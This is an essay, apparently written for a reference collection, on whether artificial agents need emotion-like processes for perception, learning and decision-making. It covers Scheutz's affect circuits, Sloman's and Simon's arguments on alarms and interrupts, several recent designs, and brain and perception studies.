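# Emotion-like processes in artificial intelligence: are they needed for perception, learning and decision-making?

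## What affect is, and five senses in which a machine might need it

Affect is the general name for states that mark things as good or bad for an agent and change what the agent does, including emotions, moods, desires and preferences. For several decades, some neuroscientists, psychologists and computer scientists have held that perception, learning and decision-making require such states, and that capable machines will need something like them. Others reply that this confuses how human brains happen to work with how any mind must work, or that the claim is true only if we stretch the word "emotion" to cover every goal.

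Much of the field called affective computing builds machines that recognise human emotion in faces, voices or text and respond suitably. *Artificial Emotion* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) surveys a different project, in which engineers build emotion states into the way a system represents its situation and makes decisions. Its definition does not require the system to feel anything as a human would. The survey reports that a growing number of researchers consider such states essential to artificial general intelligence (roughly, a machine with the full range of human mental abilities), while critics object that they add computation to tasks that have nothing to do with emotion. The two camps often mean different things by "emotion".

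### The terms

An emotion is an episode of affect about something in particular, such as fear of an approaching dog, and it changes attention, readiness to act and behaviour together. A mood lasts longer and is not about one particular thing, so an irritable person snaps at whoever comes in next. Motivation is whatever pushes an agent to change its situation, as thirst pushes an animal towards water, and it can come with or without emotion. Valence is how positive or negative a state or an object is for the agent. Joy and fear can be equally intense but have opposite valence.

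Appraisal is the evaluation of a situation against an agent's concerns, and it determines which emotion, if any, arises. For example, a train delay alarms a passenger on the way to a job interview but pleases one who is still running to catch the train.

A feeling is the conscious experience of an affective state. Dodig-Crnkovic (2025), in *Sensing, Feeling, and Origins of Cognition*, uses the word more broadly, for any case in which a system registers conditions as more or less favourable, whether or not the system is conscious. One example is starved bacteria that change which genes they express.

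Fear interrupts whatever a person is doing and prepares them to run or hide, and it also feels like something. The question of what machines need is mostly about what emotions do rather than how they feel. Adolphs (2026), in *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, treats emotions as functional states and sets aside whether experience comes with them, because nobody has clear criteria for telling whether an animal has conscious experiences. Other animal researchers write "fear-like" or "anxiety-like", which the review *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions* explains as deliberate neutrality about experience. The computer scientist Matthias Scheutz makes the same separation for an engineering reason. In *Agents with or without Emotions?* (2002), he holds that having an emotion requires certain processes of evaluation, whereas having a feeling also requires a representation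 of parts of oneself and a way to monitor it, so an engineer could build the evaluation without the rest.

Knowing about an emotion is different from having it. Adolphs describes a patient known as S.M., who had lost the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain, on both sides. She did not learn fear responses through conditioning and she handled snakes and spiders, yet she could describe what frightens people and how frightened people behave. Her case shows that someone can have the concept of fear without the state. Because she also seemed to lack the experience of fear, it does not show that the state can occur without the experience. Adolphs remarks that S.M. had the concept of fear, as a large language model does. Researchers are now testing whether language models have only the concept. Those who find internal representations of an emotion driving a model's behaviour speak of "functional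 emotions", without claiming that the model feels anything.

In machine learning, reward is a number that measures how good an agent's latest outcome was. A chess program might get 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. A value function is an estimate, learned and corrected through experience, of how much reward the agent can expect from a given situation onward. A position in the middle of a game might have a value of 0.7 although no reward has arrived yet. Both numbers rate things as better or worse, so they resemble valence, but people disagree about whether the resemblance is enough to call them affect.

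### A hunger signal and a fear signal

Scheutz's later *Architectural Roles of Affect and How to Evaluate Them in Artificial Agents* contains two control circuits that are simple enough to try these definitions on. One of them produces "hunger". A sensor reads the agent's energy, and the circuit subtracts the reading from the level the agent is set to maintain:

hunger = desired energy − actual energy

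If the desired level is 100, an agent with 90 units of energy has a hunger of 10, and an agent with 40 units has a hunger of 60. Greater hunger biases the agent more strongly towards seeking food. Eating raises the energy level, which reduces hunger until the bias disappears.

The "fear" circuit adds up threats over time. Scheutz describes it in words and leaves the exact rule open. One simple version keeps 80% of the old level at each step and adds 1 if a threat is in view:

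fear now = 0.8 × fear a step ago + 1 if there is a threat (otherwise + 0)

Three threats in a row raise the signal to 1, then 1.8, then 2.44. Over the next three steps, without a threat, it falls to 1.95, 1.56 and 1.25.

Now suppose one agent has both circuits, the food lies where a predator passes, and each unit of fear cancels 20 units of hunger (an arbitrary exchange rate). For simplicity, suppose also that the agent's energy stays at 70, so its hunger is 30. After the third threat, its fear counts for about 49 and it keeps away. Two steps after the predator has gone, fear still counts for 31, so the agent continues to keep away. One step later fear counts for 25 and the agent returns to the food. An agent with only 40 units of energy has a hunger of 60 and would have gone for the food the whole time. This is recognisably how a hungry animal behaves, and the agent does it with two sensors,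 a subtraction and a running total.

For Scheutz, whether either signal counts as affect depends on how it is connected. Its name is irrelevant, since a programmer could rename the variables x and y and the agent would behave exactly as before. To count as fear, the signal must come from a sensor that dangerous things activate, and it must reach the parts that move the agent, so that the agent avoids danger more strongly as the number grows. The same running total connected to a doorbell and a display would be a visitor counter. In one set of simulations, Scheutz and the philosopher Aaron Sloman gave agents the energy signal and let evolution determine how the agents used it. In every run, the signal came to strengthen the agents' attraction to food, and the two researchers used this result to justify the label "hunger-like". This is better than naming a variable beforehand, but it only justifies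 a claim about the signal's function.

Both circuits are affect-like mechanisms, meaning parts of an artificial agent that serve some of the functions that affect serves in animals, whether or not the agent feels anything. They are also examples of designed affect, meaning affect-like mechanisms that engineers build in deliberately rather than ones that arise in training. Under the wide definition they count as affect itself, because low energy and nearby predators are bad for the agent and the signals change its behavior.

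But a thermostat also subtracts an actual value from a desired one and acts on the difference. Unlike a thermostat, an agent that stops when it runs out of energy has something at stake, but that is a difference in what the number measures, and the circuit is the same. In the 2002 paper, Scheutz asked anyone who says that a machine has an emotion to explain what kind of state it is, why it deserves the name and how it differs from other states with that name. They should then explain how they built it and why what they built amounts to that state. Much of the work on emotional robots at the time did none of this. By that standard, the running total of threats can be called "fear-like" at most.

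### Sloman's ambiguity argument

The thermostat problem is half of Sloman's argument against the thesis that intelligence needs emotion in *What Are Emotion Theories About?* (2004). Sloman thinks the thesis depends on an ambiguity.

The thesis that intelligence requires emotion is either trivial or false, depending on what "emotion" means. If the word covers all goals and preferences, the thesis is true, but it means only that an agent must want something in order to act and prefer something in order to choose. Sloman traces this point to Hume and calls it a truism that needs no empirical evidence. If "emotion" means one subsystem interfering with or disrupting the normal working of another, which is close to what people mean when they call somebody emotional, the thesis is false. Intelligence does not require that kind of disruption, which often gets in the way of sensible decisions. The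 thesis seems both true and substantial only when the meaning of "emotion" shifts during the argument.

Sloman's remedy is to use finer categories. A general preference for saving effort and the fear of a stampeding herd differ in many ways, including how long they last. Both can be called "affect", but calling them both "emotion" invites the confusion.

The charge of emptiness still applies to some claims. Dodig-Crnkovic writes that a system that sensed without feeling would process information "without any basis for selection, preference, or prioritization". This is true almost by definition if feeling means registering conditions as better or worse. Dodig-Crnkovic's main thesis is about biology, that evaluation of this kind came before nervous systems, and it can be tested against evidence. But it would be empty to go from the definition to a conclusion about what machines lack.

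The other half of the argument is weaker, because interruption is not always a fault. When someone drops a conversation because a car is coming, one process disrupts another and the person is better off for it. Sloman accepts this, and in 1981 he and Monica Croucher argued that robots with limited resources in fast-changing surroundings would need mechanisms capable of such interruptions. The reply is that intelligence then requires the mechanism, not the emotional states it makes possible. That reply seems logically sound. But the dilemma also assumes that "emotion" must mean either every preference or disruption, and there are definitions in between.

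### Whether a middle definition escapes

Adolphs places emotions between reflexes, which are fast but narrow and rigid, and deliberate pursuit of a goal, which is flexible but too slow for a charging tiger. An emotion, on this account, has most of the features on a provisional list. Reflexes already have two of them, priority over other behaviour and valence. Scalability means the state comes in degrees, as when anxiety mounts to fear and then to panic, and persistence means it lasts for some time. Generalization means many different inputs (a tiger, a bear, a person with a gun) produce the same state, which can then lead to hiding, running or fighting, whereas a knee-jerk has one trigger and one movement. Adolphs leaves out hunger and thirst, because they are not about anything in the environment, and moods, because they are not short episodes.

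Scheutz's hunger signal is a motivation, not an emotion, on this test. The fear signal does better because it has valence, comes in degrees, outlasts the threat and can override feeding. But it fails on generalization, at least if it has a single threat sensor and a single effect. An engineer could partly fix this by adding a second sensor, such as one for sudden noises, and letting the signal also speed up movement and cut planning short. The definition excludes thermostats and knee-jerk reflexes, so it is not empty, and it does not treat emotion as a malfunction. To that extent, it avoids Sloman's dilemma.

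However, this is one of several definitions. Paul and Mendl (2018), in *Animal emotion*, distinguish descriptive definitions, which record how people use a word, from prescriptive ones, in which researchers stipulate what they will study. They compare three prescriptive definitions and find that a different set of animals counts as emotional under each.

Fruit flies and perhaps roundworms meet the criteria in an earlier list by Anderson and Adolphs: valence, scalability, persistence and generalization. A recent paper, *Behavioural and neurogenetic evidence for emotion primitives in the fruit fly Drosophila*, applied the list to flies in an open arena. Longer isolation or mechanical shock changed the flies' behaviour more, and for most treatments the change persisted after the treatment ended.

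Edmund Rolls defines emotions as states that rewards and punishers produce. A reward is anything an animal will work for, and the work has to be an arbitrary, learned action, such as a rat pressing a lever. A single cell swimming up a chemical gradient towards food is not working for a reward in this sense.

Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine tie emotion to a more demanding kind of learning, in which the animal knows what its action will bring about. In one of Balleine's experiments, rats that were not hungry learned to press a lever for an unfamiliar food. Those that were later hungry pressed no more than those that were not, unless they had already eaten that food while hungry. They had to learn from eating it that hunger made it worth more. Dickinson and Balleine suggest that emotion carries this discovery from the older systems that respond to food to the newer ones that plan for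 it.

Whether a machine has emotion also depends on which of these criteria is used. The fear signal has most of the features on Anderson and Adolphs's list but fails Rolls's test, because the agent learns nothing. A simple program that learns by reward arguably passes Rolls's test even if nothing in it persists the way an emotion does. So on Rolls's definition, "learning machines need emotion" comes close to meaning "machines that learn by reward need reward", and Sloman's complaint applies again.

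Adolphs's definition leaves open whether a given machine has work to do between reflex and deliberation. Adolphs would expect an engineer to build the listed features into an artificial system for that work, because they are good design when time is short. An agent that could deliberate fast enough for its surroundings would have no such work to do. This middle definition therefore keeps the thesis from being empty, but it supports only the claim that emotion-like processes are useful, which is weaker than the claim that machines need them.

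### Five claims

Someone who writes that machines need emotion may be making any of these claims:

1. Any agent needs preferences.
2. Capable agents will be able to enter emotion-like states as a by-product of other mechanisms.
3. No agent could be capable without affect.
4. Affect is a useful solution under limited time and knowledge.
5. Dealing with people requires affect.

Sloman's truism is that agents need preferences, and no experiment bears on it. An agent that ranked no outcome above any other would have no basis for choosing one action over another. What form preferences should take (a reward number, a list of goals, an energy level to keep up) is still a design question, but results on that question do not count for or against the truism.

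Testing the by-product claim means looking inside capable systems whose builders put in no emotion. Scheutz draws a comparison with a computer that locks up because every process is waiting for something that another waiting process holds. No one designed the lock-up, and the computer has no use for it. Emotion-like states in a trained system could also be undesigned and useless, so finding them supports the by-product claim but is not by itself evidence that the system needs them. To test whether it does, an experimenter would have to remove the states and see whether the system lost the ability.

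One clear counterexample would refute the claim that no agent could be capable without affect. The two sides would first have to agree on what counts as capable and what counts as affect. They could not define affect to include every preference, because that would make a counterexample impossible. Evidence from patients with brain damage cannot establish the claim on its own. The neurologist Antonio Damasio argues from such patients, but Sloman objects that two abilities can depend on a shared mechanism without either requiring the other. Strong support would require an argument that covers every possible design. A long record of affect-free designs that failed until someone added an affective mechanism would be weaker but still substantial evidence.

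Usefulness is the easiest of the five to test. Researchers can build two agents for the same task, one with the affect-like mechanism and one without, and compare them in different environments. Scheutz insists on dividing performance by the resources used. A chess program that searches exhaustively will win more games than one that uses something like frustration or pleasure to pick good-enough moves, but the fair comparison is games won per unit of computation.

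Scheutz's example of a robot with a mood shows what the mechanism is supposed to buy. The robot is lost in a noisy building, does not know that the noise defeats its speech recognition, and has to decide whether to go on asking for directions. It keeps two numbers between 0 and 1, P for recent successes and N for recent failures, both of which fade with time. Before each attempt it calculates

expected utility = (1 + P² − N²) × chance of success × benefit − cost

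Suppose the robot estimates its chance of being understood at 0.5, the benefit at 10 and the cost at 3, and each failure moves N 30% of the remaining way to 1. If we ignore fading, the expected utility starts at 2.0 and drops to 1.55, 0.70 and −0.16 over three failures. The robot then gives up without having worked out its true chance of being understood. N acts as a mood because failures at unrelated tasks also raise it, but this is a flaw too, since those failures make the robot give up sooner. Scheutz recommends this method only when more accurate information is missing.

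If a non-affective rule did as well with the same resources, that would count against the usefulness of affect. Scheutz's simulations of agents competing for food gave mixed results. The benefits of very simple planning did not make up for the resources it used. But agents that tallied their past wins and losses in conflicts, and used the tally to decide who should get the food, survived in greater numbers than agents with standing dispositions such as general anxiety.

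The claim about people conflates recognising emotion, showing it and having it. As Scheutz points out, an agent could measure human emotional states with none of its own, and an agent that looks emotional need not have any emotions. Evidence that people respond well to a machine that seems sympathetic therefore doesn't show whether the machine needs to have affect. A proper test would keep the outward behaviour the same and vary the mechanism that produces it. A defender of the claim could reply that only an agent with the real mechanism would keep up the behaviour over months of unscripted interaction. Testing that prediction would mean running the comparison for months and deciding in advance whether success means that people like the agent or that they get more done with it.

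## Emotion as interruption and ranking of goals under time pressure

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, gave an early argument that affect is useful when time is short. Simon was answering the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had objected that computer programs lacked emotions and pursued one goal at a time, whereas human thought always involves feeling and serves many motives. Simon's subject was human behaviour, but the premises could also be true of a machine:

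1. The agent has many needs and goals.
2. It can attend to only a few things at once.
3. Threats and opportunities arise without warning, and some have deadlines.

Simon concluded that such an agent needs a mechanism that interrupts its current activity and puts a more urgent goal first. In his account, emotion is that mechanism.

### Why a queue is not enough

Simon acknowledged that the first two premises do not establish a need for emotion. An agent that does one thing at a time can put its goals in a queue, so that someone who gets hungry while writing a letter finishes the letter and then eats. This works as long as the goals together take up a small part of the available time and each need registers early enough. Hunger, for instance, has to start while there is still time to find food. Needs that recur regularly, such as sleep, can be met on a fixed timetable. The agent also needs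 rules for when to stop working on a goal. It might stop because it has succeeded, because the result is good enough, because time is up or because too many attempts have failed. Simon calls the last two rules "impatience" and "discouragement", but does not count them as emotions.

Simon adds an interrupt system because a queue fails when something cannot wait. The system checks for urgent conditions while the main activity continues, and it can set that activity aside. The triggers can be sudden events, bodily needs or memories, such as a thought that makes someone anxious. For each bodily need, Simon suggests a number that rises with the time since the agent last met the need and causes an interruption when it crosses a threshold. The number should rise faster for needs with smaller reserves, so thirst becomes urgent sooner than hunger.

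Simon identified this system with emotion because sudden, intense stimuli interrupt what people are doing and arouse their bodies, and people usually report feelings when this happens. This suggests that interruption and emotion often occur together in people, but not that every interruption is an emotion. Simon also conceded that the theory probably does not cover some emotions, such as being deeply moved by music.

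The theory predicts that emotion should fade as a task becomes familiar. For example, a learner on a bicycle keeps breaking off a conversation to attend to the road, while a skilled cyclist can do both. Emotion should also be strongest around other people, because they are the most active and unpredictable part of our surroundings. Interruption should normally help, but it becomes disruptive when the stimulus persists and keeps interrupting the response as well, so that the person never finishes dealing with the emergency.

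The second premise is the least likely to hold for a machine. A computer can run a battery monitor and a route planner on separate processors, so neither has to stop for the other. Simon argued that when the parts of such a design depend heavily on each other, they need a coordinator, which must do things one at a time. A robot also has only one body, so it cannot drive to a charger and to a customer at the same time, however much computing power it has.

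### Alarms and their by-products

Sloman and Croucher (1981), in *Why robots will have emotions*, developed this idea by arguing that when something fulfils or violates one motive, even in imagination, it can disturb processes that serve another. For example, someone who remembers an unpaid bill while reading a report may keep losing concentration. Sloman (1990), in *Emotions*, a post to an online discussion group, noted that the mechanisms an agent needs for managing its motives can "incidentally" generate emotional states. Nausea would require a body or a simulation of one, but a mind with almost no body could still be excited about a mathematical discovery and disappointed when it turned out to be wrong.

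Sloman (2001), in *Beyond Shallow Models of Emotion*, fits these mechanisms into CogAff, a general scheme for describing the designs of animal and artificial minds. It has three layers:

- Reactive processes respond directly to what the agent senses.
- Deliberative processes work out what would happen if the agent did one thing or another.
- Meta-management monitors the agent's own thinking and sometimes redirects it.

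Deliberation is slow, so the scheme also includes alarms. These are fast pattern detectors that take input from many parts of the system and can redirect all of it at once. Sloman calls them "stupid" because they match patterns without analysing the situation. They make mistakes, but training can improve them. A filter protects deliberation from constant interruption, and its threshold can rise during urgent and intricate work so that only strong signals get through.

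Different emotions need different layers. An agent with only reactive processes and an alarm can be startled. To be apprehensive about a risky plan, it also needs deliberation. Infatuation and humiliation involve partly losing control of one's own attention, so they are only possible for an agent that had some control over it.

Sloman later complained that many readers had taken the 1981 paper to mean that intelligence requires emotions, when it requires only the mechanism that can produce them. He compares this to a computer that "thrashes" because it runs so many programs at once that it spends more time moving data in and out of memory than doing useful work. Damage that restricted the computer to one program at a time would end the thrashing, but also the benefits of running several programs. This doesn't mean the computer needs to thrash, since adding memory would reduce the thrashing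 and improve performance. Likewise, an agent that deliberated faster and with better information would have less need for alarms to override its deliberation.

The by-product argument is convincing for infatuation but less so for fright. An alarm is only useful if it sometimes goes off. If being frightened is just the state of an agent while an alarm is in control, then an agent that needs the alarm also needs to be frightened now and then. Thrashing is different because it never helps the computer. Sloman accepts that some emotions have important biological roles, such as aggression in defence of a nest. So the argument doesn't settle whether any given emotion is a mere by-product.

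Alvarado, Adams and Burbeck (2002), in *The Role of Emotion in an Architecture of Mind*, a report from IBM's research division, disagree more broadly with Sloman. They treat emotion as a component that coordinates the layers of a mind. Without it, they argue, designers would have to foresee every conflict between processes and specify a response. They propose to handle most of this coordination with two quantities, valence and arousal (how activated the system is). Strong arousal would narrow attention and weak arousal would widen it, while learning would determine which events matter. They also cite experiments in which good moods improved people's problem-solving, an effect that alarms do not explain well.

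Ten subsystems form 45 pairs that might conflict, so a rule for each pair would require 45 rules, whereas a shared signal needs only ten, one for how each subsystem responds. However, a signal made of two numbers carries much less information than 45 specific rules, and some conflicts may need the specific rule. Alvarado and colleagues expected common sense and language understanding to emerge in Joshua Blue, the system they were designing, but that expectation is not evidence that the signal is enough. They also concede that a designer could call the coordinating process something other than emotion without changing its function. Part of the dispute is therefore about the word "emotion", which Sloman mostly uses for the disturbance and Alvarado and colleagues use for the coordinator.

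### A robot with a low battery

Suppose a delivery robot is planning its next route when its battery alarm fires at 20%. The robot uses 1% of its charge per minute and the charger is 12 minutes away. Finishing the plan and making the deliveries would take 40 minutes. If charging has to wait until that work is done, the battery will run out halfway through. If the alarm can interrupt, the robot saves its unfinished plan and reaches the charger with 8% left.

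Any ordinary computer can interrupt its work and re-rank its tasks. When a device sends an interrupt, the processor stores its place in the current program, runs a short routine to handle the signal and then returns. A scheduler can re-rank the waiting tasks, and it can raise the priority of charging as the battery runs down, much like the rising drive in Simon's account. Interrupts and scheduling together do everything that Simon's argument strictly requires, but nobody thinks they give an operating system emotions. Simon himself pointed to EPAM, an early program that simulated rote learning, which could break off its learning when a new syllable appeared.

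An emotion would last longer than an interrupt. If the alarm switched off as soon as the charge rose above 20%, the robot would leave the charger at 21%, turn back a minute later when the alarm fired again, and never deliver anything. This is Simon's disruptive kind of interruption. Engineers would fix it by adding a second threshold, so that the robot keeps charging until it reaches, say, 80%. This requires one extra number. A longer after-effect is riskier. In Scheutz's example of the robot that asks for directions, a run of 20 failures still makes the robot give up sooner 100 time steps later. A similar after-effect would help the delivery robot if one low battery predicted another, perhaps because the battery was wearing out. Otherwise it would make the robot too cautious.

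An emotion also changes many processes at once. A frightened animal stops feeding, looks around and gets ready to run. The robot could likewise slow down, shorten its planning, switch off unnecessary sensors and refuse new jobs. It could also raise its filter threshold, so that an imminent collision still interrupts it but a request for a chat does not. Phones do something similar in low-power mode, when they dim the screen and cut background activity. One shared signal makes it easier to add a subsystem, which only needs a rule for responding to that signal.

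Learned triggers differ most from an ordinary interrupt, which fires under conditions that a programmer has fixed. If the robot has run out of power on a steep ramp, it could learn to treat the next steep ramp as a warning even with its battery at 40%. Simon expected stimuli to gain and lose the power to interrupt in this way. An engineer could implement this by connecting a trained classifier to the interrupt, but the classifier would sometimes be wrong, and a robot that had learned the wrong lesson might avoid every ramp in the building.

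Engineers can add each of these features without the others. A robot with all of them would have most of what Adolphs requires of an emotion, including persistence and a response that many different inputs can trigger. Simon's argument doesn't show that a machine needs all of these features, because its premises support only the need for an interrupt. Whether the other features are worth adding depends on their drawbacks and on what the agent has to do.

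### Comparing agents at equal cost

Most existing designs use emotion to bias choices. *A Review of 40 Years of Cognitive Architecture Research* (2016) covers systems that combine perception, memory and action in one general design, and finds that their artificial emotions are typically short-lived states that influence other processes. In one such system, CoJACK, morale and fear can change which plan the agent selects. Another, ASMO, has drives, including a liking for the colour red and for praise, that alter the weights that determine its next action.

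Scheutz lists twelve roles that affect might have in an artificial agent. The first four are raising alarms, choosing actions, adapting behaviour and regulating social life. Affect might also supply the evaluations from which an agent learns, create motives, create or re-rank goals, and filter information from different sources. It might focus attention, influence which memories the agent recalls, choose a problem-solving strategy, and represent what a situation is like for the agent. When Scheutz made the list, researchers had mostly studied the first few roles and had done little work on how affect interacts with planning and reasoning, including the re-ranking of goals.

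To test a mechanism in any of these roles, Scheutz divides performance by the resources used to keep each component in place, run its computations and carry out operations such as starting or stopping a process. If one design leaves 60 survivors and uses 30 units of resources, and another leaves 80 and uses 50, the first scores higher, at 2.0 against 1.6. This measure suits animals, because their brains use energy that they must get from food. It is less suitable for the delivery robot if a hospital depends on it, because the hospital might gladly pay more for fewer failures.

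The experimenter also has to vary the settings, such as how quickly fear fades, since a design could lose just because it was badly tuned. Scheutz calls one family of designs "relatively better" than another if its best member beats every member of the other family, and "absolutely better" if it wins at every setting. Evolution is likely to favour the relatively better family because it searches for good settings, while an engineer would always prefer an absolutely better one.

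Scheutz's main experiments put simulated agents on an unlimited flat surface with scattered food. In each time step, every agent senses its surroundings and chooses an action, and then all of them act at once. Agents must eat to survive and reproduce, and two that reach the same food may fight over it or leave. The usual measure of success is the average number of survivors after many generations, across many starting positions.

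The simplest agents are pulled towards food and pushed away from obstacles with fixed strength. In affective agents, the strength of each pull changes with an internal state. Suppose food lies to the left and water lies equally far to the right. Two equal, fixed pulls cancel out, but an affective agent that is hungrier than it is thirsty will go left. Hunger-like and thirst-like control of this kind evolved across many environments in Scheutz and Sloman's simulations. In further simulations, Scheutz found that fear-like states were likely to evolve but anger-like states were not. Agents could also learn some of the connections during their lifetimes.

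Groups whose members truthfully displayed their fear and took each other's fear into account also foraged significantly better than groups that gave no such signals. But every truthful strategy did worse when agents could misrepresent what they were about to do.

Affective agents did worst in conflicts over food, where those with fixed dispositions lost to agents that kept a tally of past wins and losses. In one comparison, agents disposed to avoid their own kind and be aggressive towards others lost to the tally-keepers at every setting tested. Scheutz's overview gives the direction of these results but not their size. Most of the experiments also used a single overall cost instead of the detailed accounting that the method calls for.

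This result also may not count against affect in general. Scheutz calls the agents that keep tallies rational, but the mood of the robot that asks for directions is also a running record of successes and failures. The mood differs mainly in that it fades and includes results from unrelated tasks. The experiment therefore supports the narrower conclusion that a record of the relevant events can work better than a general disposition when the agent is able to keep such a record.

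### Choosing the next task

Simon's interrupt handles emergencies, but an agent also has to decide what to do when nothing is urgent. In *Emotions as Abstract Evaluation Criteria in Biological and Artificial Intelligences*, Gros (2021) proposes that emotions guide this choice by rating activities after the agent has finished them. In Gros's example, a program that chooses which game to play next might rate a game as satisfying if it won, challenging if its estimated chance of winning fell dangerously low at some point, and boring if that chance stayed above 70% throughout.

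The agent has a preset "character", which states how often it should have each kind of experience. Suppose the target is 50% satisfying, 30% challenging and 20% boring, and the agent has learned the following about two games:

| | Satisfying | Challenging | Boring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Chess | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Half of each | 50% | 30% | 20% |

This agent should divide its time equally between the two games. An agent whose target was 44% satisfying, 42% challenging and 14% boring should play Go 80% of the time. When no mixture matches the target exactly, the agent minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. An agent can also correct for bad luck. If five of the first agent's last ten games were boring, it is 30 percentage points over its target for boredom and has a reason to choose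 Go next.

Gros argues that no agent could calculate the best course for its whole life, because forecasting gets exponentially harder the further ahead it looks. From this and the variety of human emotions, Gros concludes that an AI at or above the human level would need a rich set of emotional states. The premise is plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow. An agent that cannot calculate the best course needs some shortcut, but it could use fixed quotas or simple trial and error instead of emotions. Gros offers no simulation comparing emotions with these alternatives.

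The scheme is appealing because "boring" could apply to any activity, so an engineer could add a new one without rewriting the rules for choosing. But the engineer would still have to define boredom for that activity. Gros's example of a new activity is a chat room, which has no estimated chance of winning on which to base the definition.

*Synthetic Emotions and Consciousness* (Borotschnig, 2025) describes emotion as a shortcut for choosing individual actions. Its controller first sorts the situation into a category. Unmet needs then produce an initial affective state, and the controller looks up similar past episodes, each stored with an emotional tag. The lookup returns an overall hunch but no details of what happened. The controller combines this hunch with the initial state to form a single state that favours a broad policy, such as approaching or fleeing. It then picks an action to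 carry out the policy, rates the result and stores the new episode. Borotschnig's wider aim is to find out whether such a controller can avoid the features that major theories associate with consciousness.

Suppose the delivery robot comes to a steep ramp with a low battery and, based on its need for power, rates the situation at −0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1. Three similar episodes in its memory have tags of −0.9, −0.7 and +0.1, which average −0.5. Borotschnig does not specify how to combine the two scores, but with equal weights the result is −0.4, and the robot turns back without working out whether it could climb the ramp. An engineer could build much of this without thinking of it as emotion, because a machine learning technique called episodic control already reuses the values of remembered situations.

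Borotschnig presents the design as a thought experiment and warns that such shortcuts can mislead an agent when an opponent is trying to exploit it or when its surroundings change quickly. This complicates the argument from time pressure, because rapid change leaves the least time to think but also makes old episodes a poor guide to new ones. Borotschnig suggests that affect should often guide slower reasoning instead of replacing it. That would prevent some of the mistakes but take some of the time that the shortcut was meant to save.

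## Whether emotion can be separated from perception and thought in the brain

Most of the designs discussed so far add emotion to an agent as a separate part, such as an alarm, a hunger signal or a running score that acts as a mood. In *Do Intelligent Robots Need Emotion?*, the neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa (2017) takes it as settled that intelligent robots need emotion, but he objects to adding it as an "emotion module" that influences a few other components, as many proposals do. He thinks emotion and motivation should be merged with every component that processes information, so that they influence those components and are influenced by them.

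Suppose a robot is collecting rocks. If emotion were an added module, the vision system would identify a rock and the module would then rate it as worth having. In Pessoa's design, the rock's importance would already affect how the vision system processes the image, which memories the robot retrieves and which plans it considers. Pessoa agrees that emotion, like attention, favours some inputs over others, but thinks the comparison leaves out too much, because emotion, perception and thought all affect one another at the same time.

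This thesis holds that emotion affects every part of an intelligent system and that no separate part produces it. An engineer could accept the first claim and reject the second, because a single part can affect a whole system, as when one panel sounds the fire alarm in every room of a building.

In *Robot cognition requires machines that both think and feel* (2018), an essay for a general audience in the magazine Aeon, Pessoa doubts that "true intelligence" can exist without emotion to determine what matters to the agent. Pessoa means the kind of intelligence that people recognise in each other, not skill at chess or Go. *Emotion in Future Intelligent Machines* (2020), which Pessoa wrote with Marwen Belkaïd, also argues that existing robots' models of emotion are limited and often have little to do with what neuroscientists have found.

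### The wiring of the brain

Pessoa argues that emotional and cognitive behaviour both come from shifting groups of brain areas that work together, in which highly connected areas called hubs pass information between the others. Many neuroscientists have instead treated the amygdala as a centre for emotion and the lateral prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, as a centre for reasoning, a division Pessoa rejects.

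The anatomy fits this account fairly well. The review *Emotion Beyond Bias* describes two-way connections between one part of the amygdala and much of the cortex, including regions that people use to deliberate. The prefrontal cortex can strengthen the amygdala's responses as well as weaken them, so it does more than hold emotion back. *Internal valence modulates the speed of object recognition* (Panichello, Kveraga and colleagues, 2017) notes that the amygdala also sends signals to the primary visual cortex, where cortical processing of what the eyes detect begins. The orbitofrontal cortex, an area above the eyes that helps represent how good or bad things are, connects directly to the regions that recognise objects.

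*Specific and segregated changes to the functional connectome* (Markett, Jawinski and colleagues, 2020) analysed brain scans of 843 people who were looking at angry and fearful faces. It found that the faces affected all of the brain's intrinsic networks, which are sets of regions whose activity tends to rise and fall together. But a scan of this kind can't show whether a network could do its usual work without that influence.

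Arbib and Fellous (2004), in *Emotions: from brain to robot*, conclude from a review of the neuroscience that no central system computes emotion and that emotion and cognition cannot easily be separated. They pay particular attention to neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that a few small groups of cells release across large areas of the brain. They compare these signals to a scream, which carries almost no information about the danger but strongly affects what people do.

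In *Affect is a form of cognition*, Duncan and Barrett (2007) argue that people experience affect and cognition differently, but that they are not two kinds of process in the brain. Affect changes how the brain processes sensory information, so it does things that psychologists normally count as cognitive. They also think that normal consciousness, fluent language and memory depend on affect.

Even if affect is a form of cognition, a system might have cognition without affect, just as a machine can perceive without smell. The more important claim is that other abilities depend on affect. Dense connections between two brain systems show only that they can influence each other, so researchers have to test that claim by changing people's emotions or studying people with brain damage.

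### Fearful faces and faint patterns

One such test measured contrast sensitivity, which is how well someone can see a pattern that barely differs from its background. Phelps, Ling and Carrasco (2006), in *Emotion Facilitates Perception and Potentiates the Perceptual Benefits of Attention*, briefly showed people a fearful or a neutral face and then asked them to judge the tilt of a striped patch. They varied the contrast of the patch and whether the faces drew attention to one place or spread it over several. People were more sensitive to contrast after a fearful face, wherever their attention was. Attention also helped them more when a fearful face attracted it.

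Barbot and Carrasco (2018) later tested, in *Emotion and anxiety potentiate the way attention alters visual appearance*, whether such faces also change how the patch looks. Twenty people saw two striped patches at once, to the left and right of where they were looking. One patch always had 20% contrast, and the other varied between 6.3% and 63%. On each trial, people pressed one button to report the tilt of whichever patch seemed to have more contrast. Their responses showed both which patch they had chosen and how accurately they saw its tilt.

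Just before the patches appeared, a face flashed up on one side or both. The face was unrelated to the right answer. When it appeared on only one side, the patch there seemed to have more contrast, so a patch with less than 20% contrast could look equal to a 20% patch on the other side. Fearful faces had a larger effect than neutral ones on both perceived contrast (by 0.96 standard deviations) and accuracy (by 0.63).

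Fearful and neutral faces differ in ways unrelated to fear, such as how much of the white of the eye is visible. To control for this, Barbot and Carrasco also showed the faces upside down, which keeps those differences but makes the expression hard to recognise. Upside-down fearful faces had no more effect than neutral ones. In a second experiment with 20 people, they left half a second between the face and the patches, and the extra effect of fear disappeared. They expected this if the effect depended on the brief, involuntary shift of attention that a sudden sight causes.

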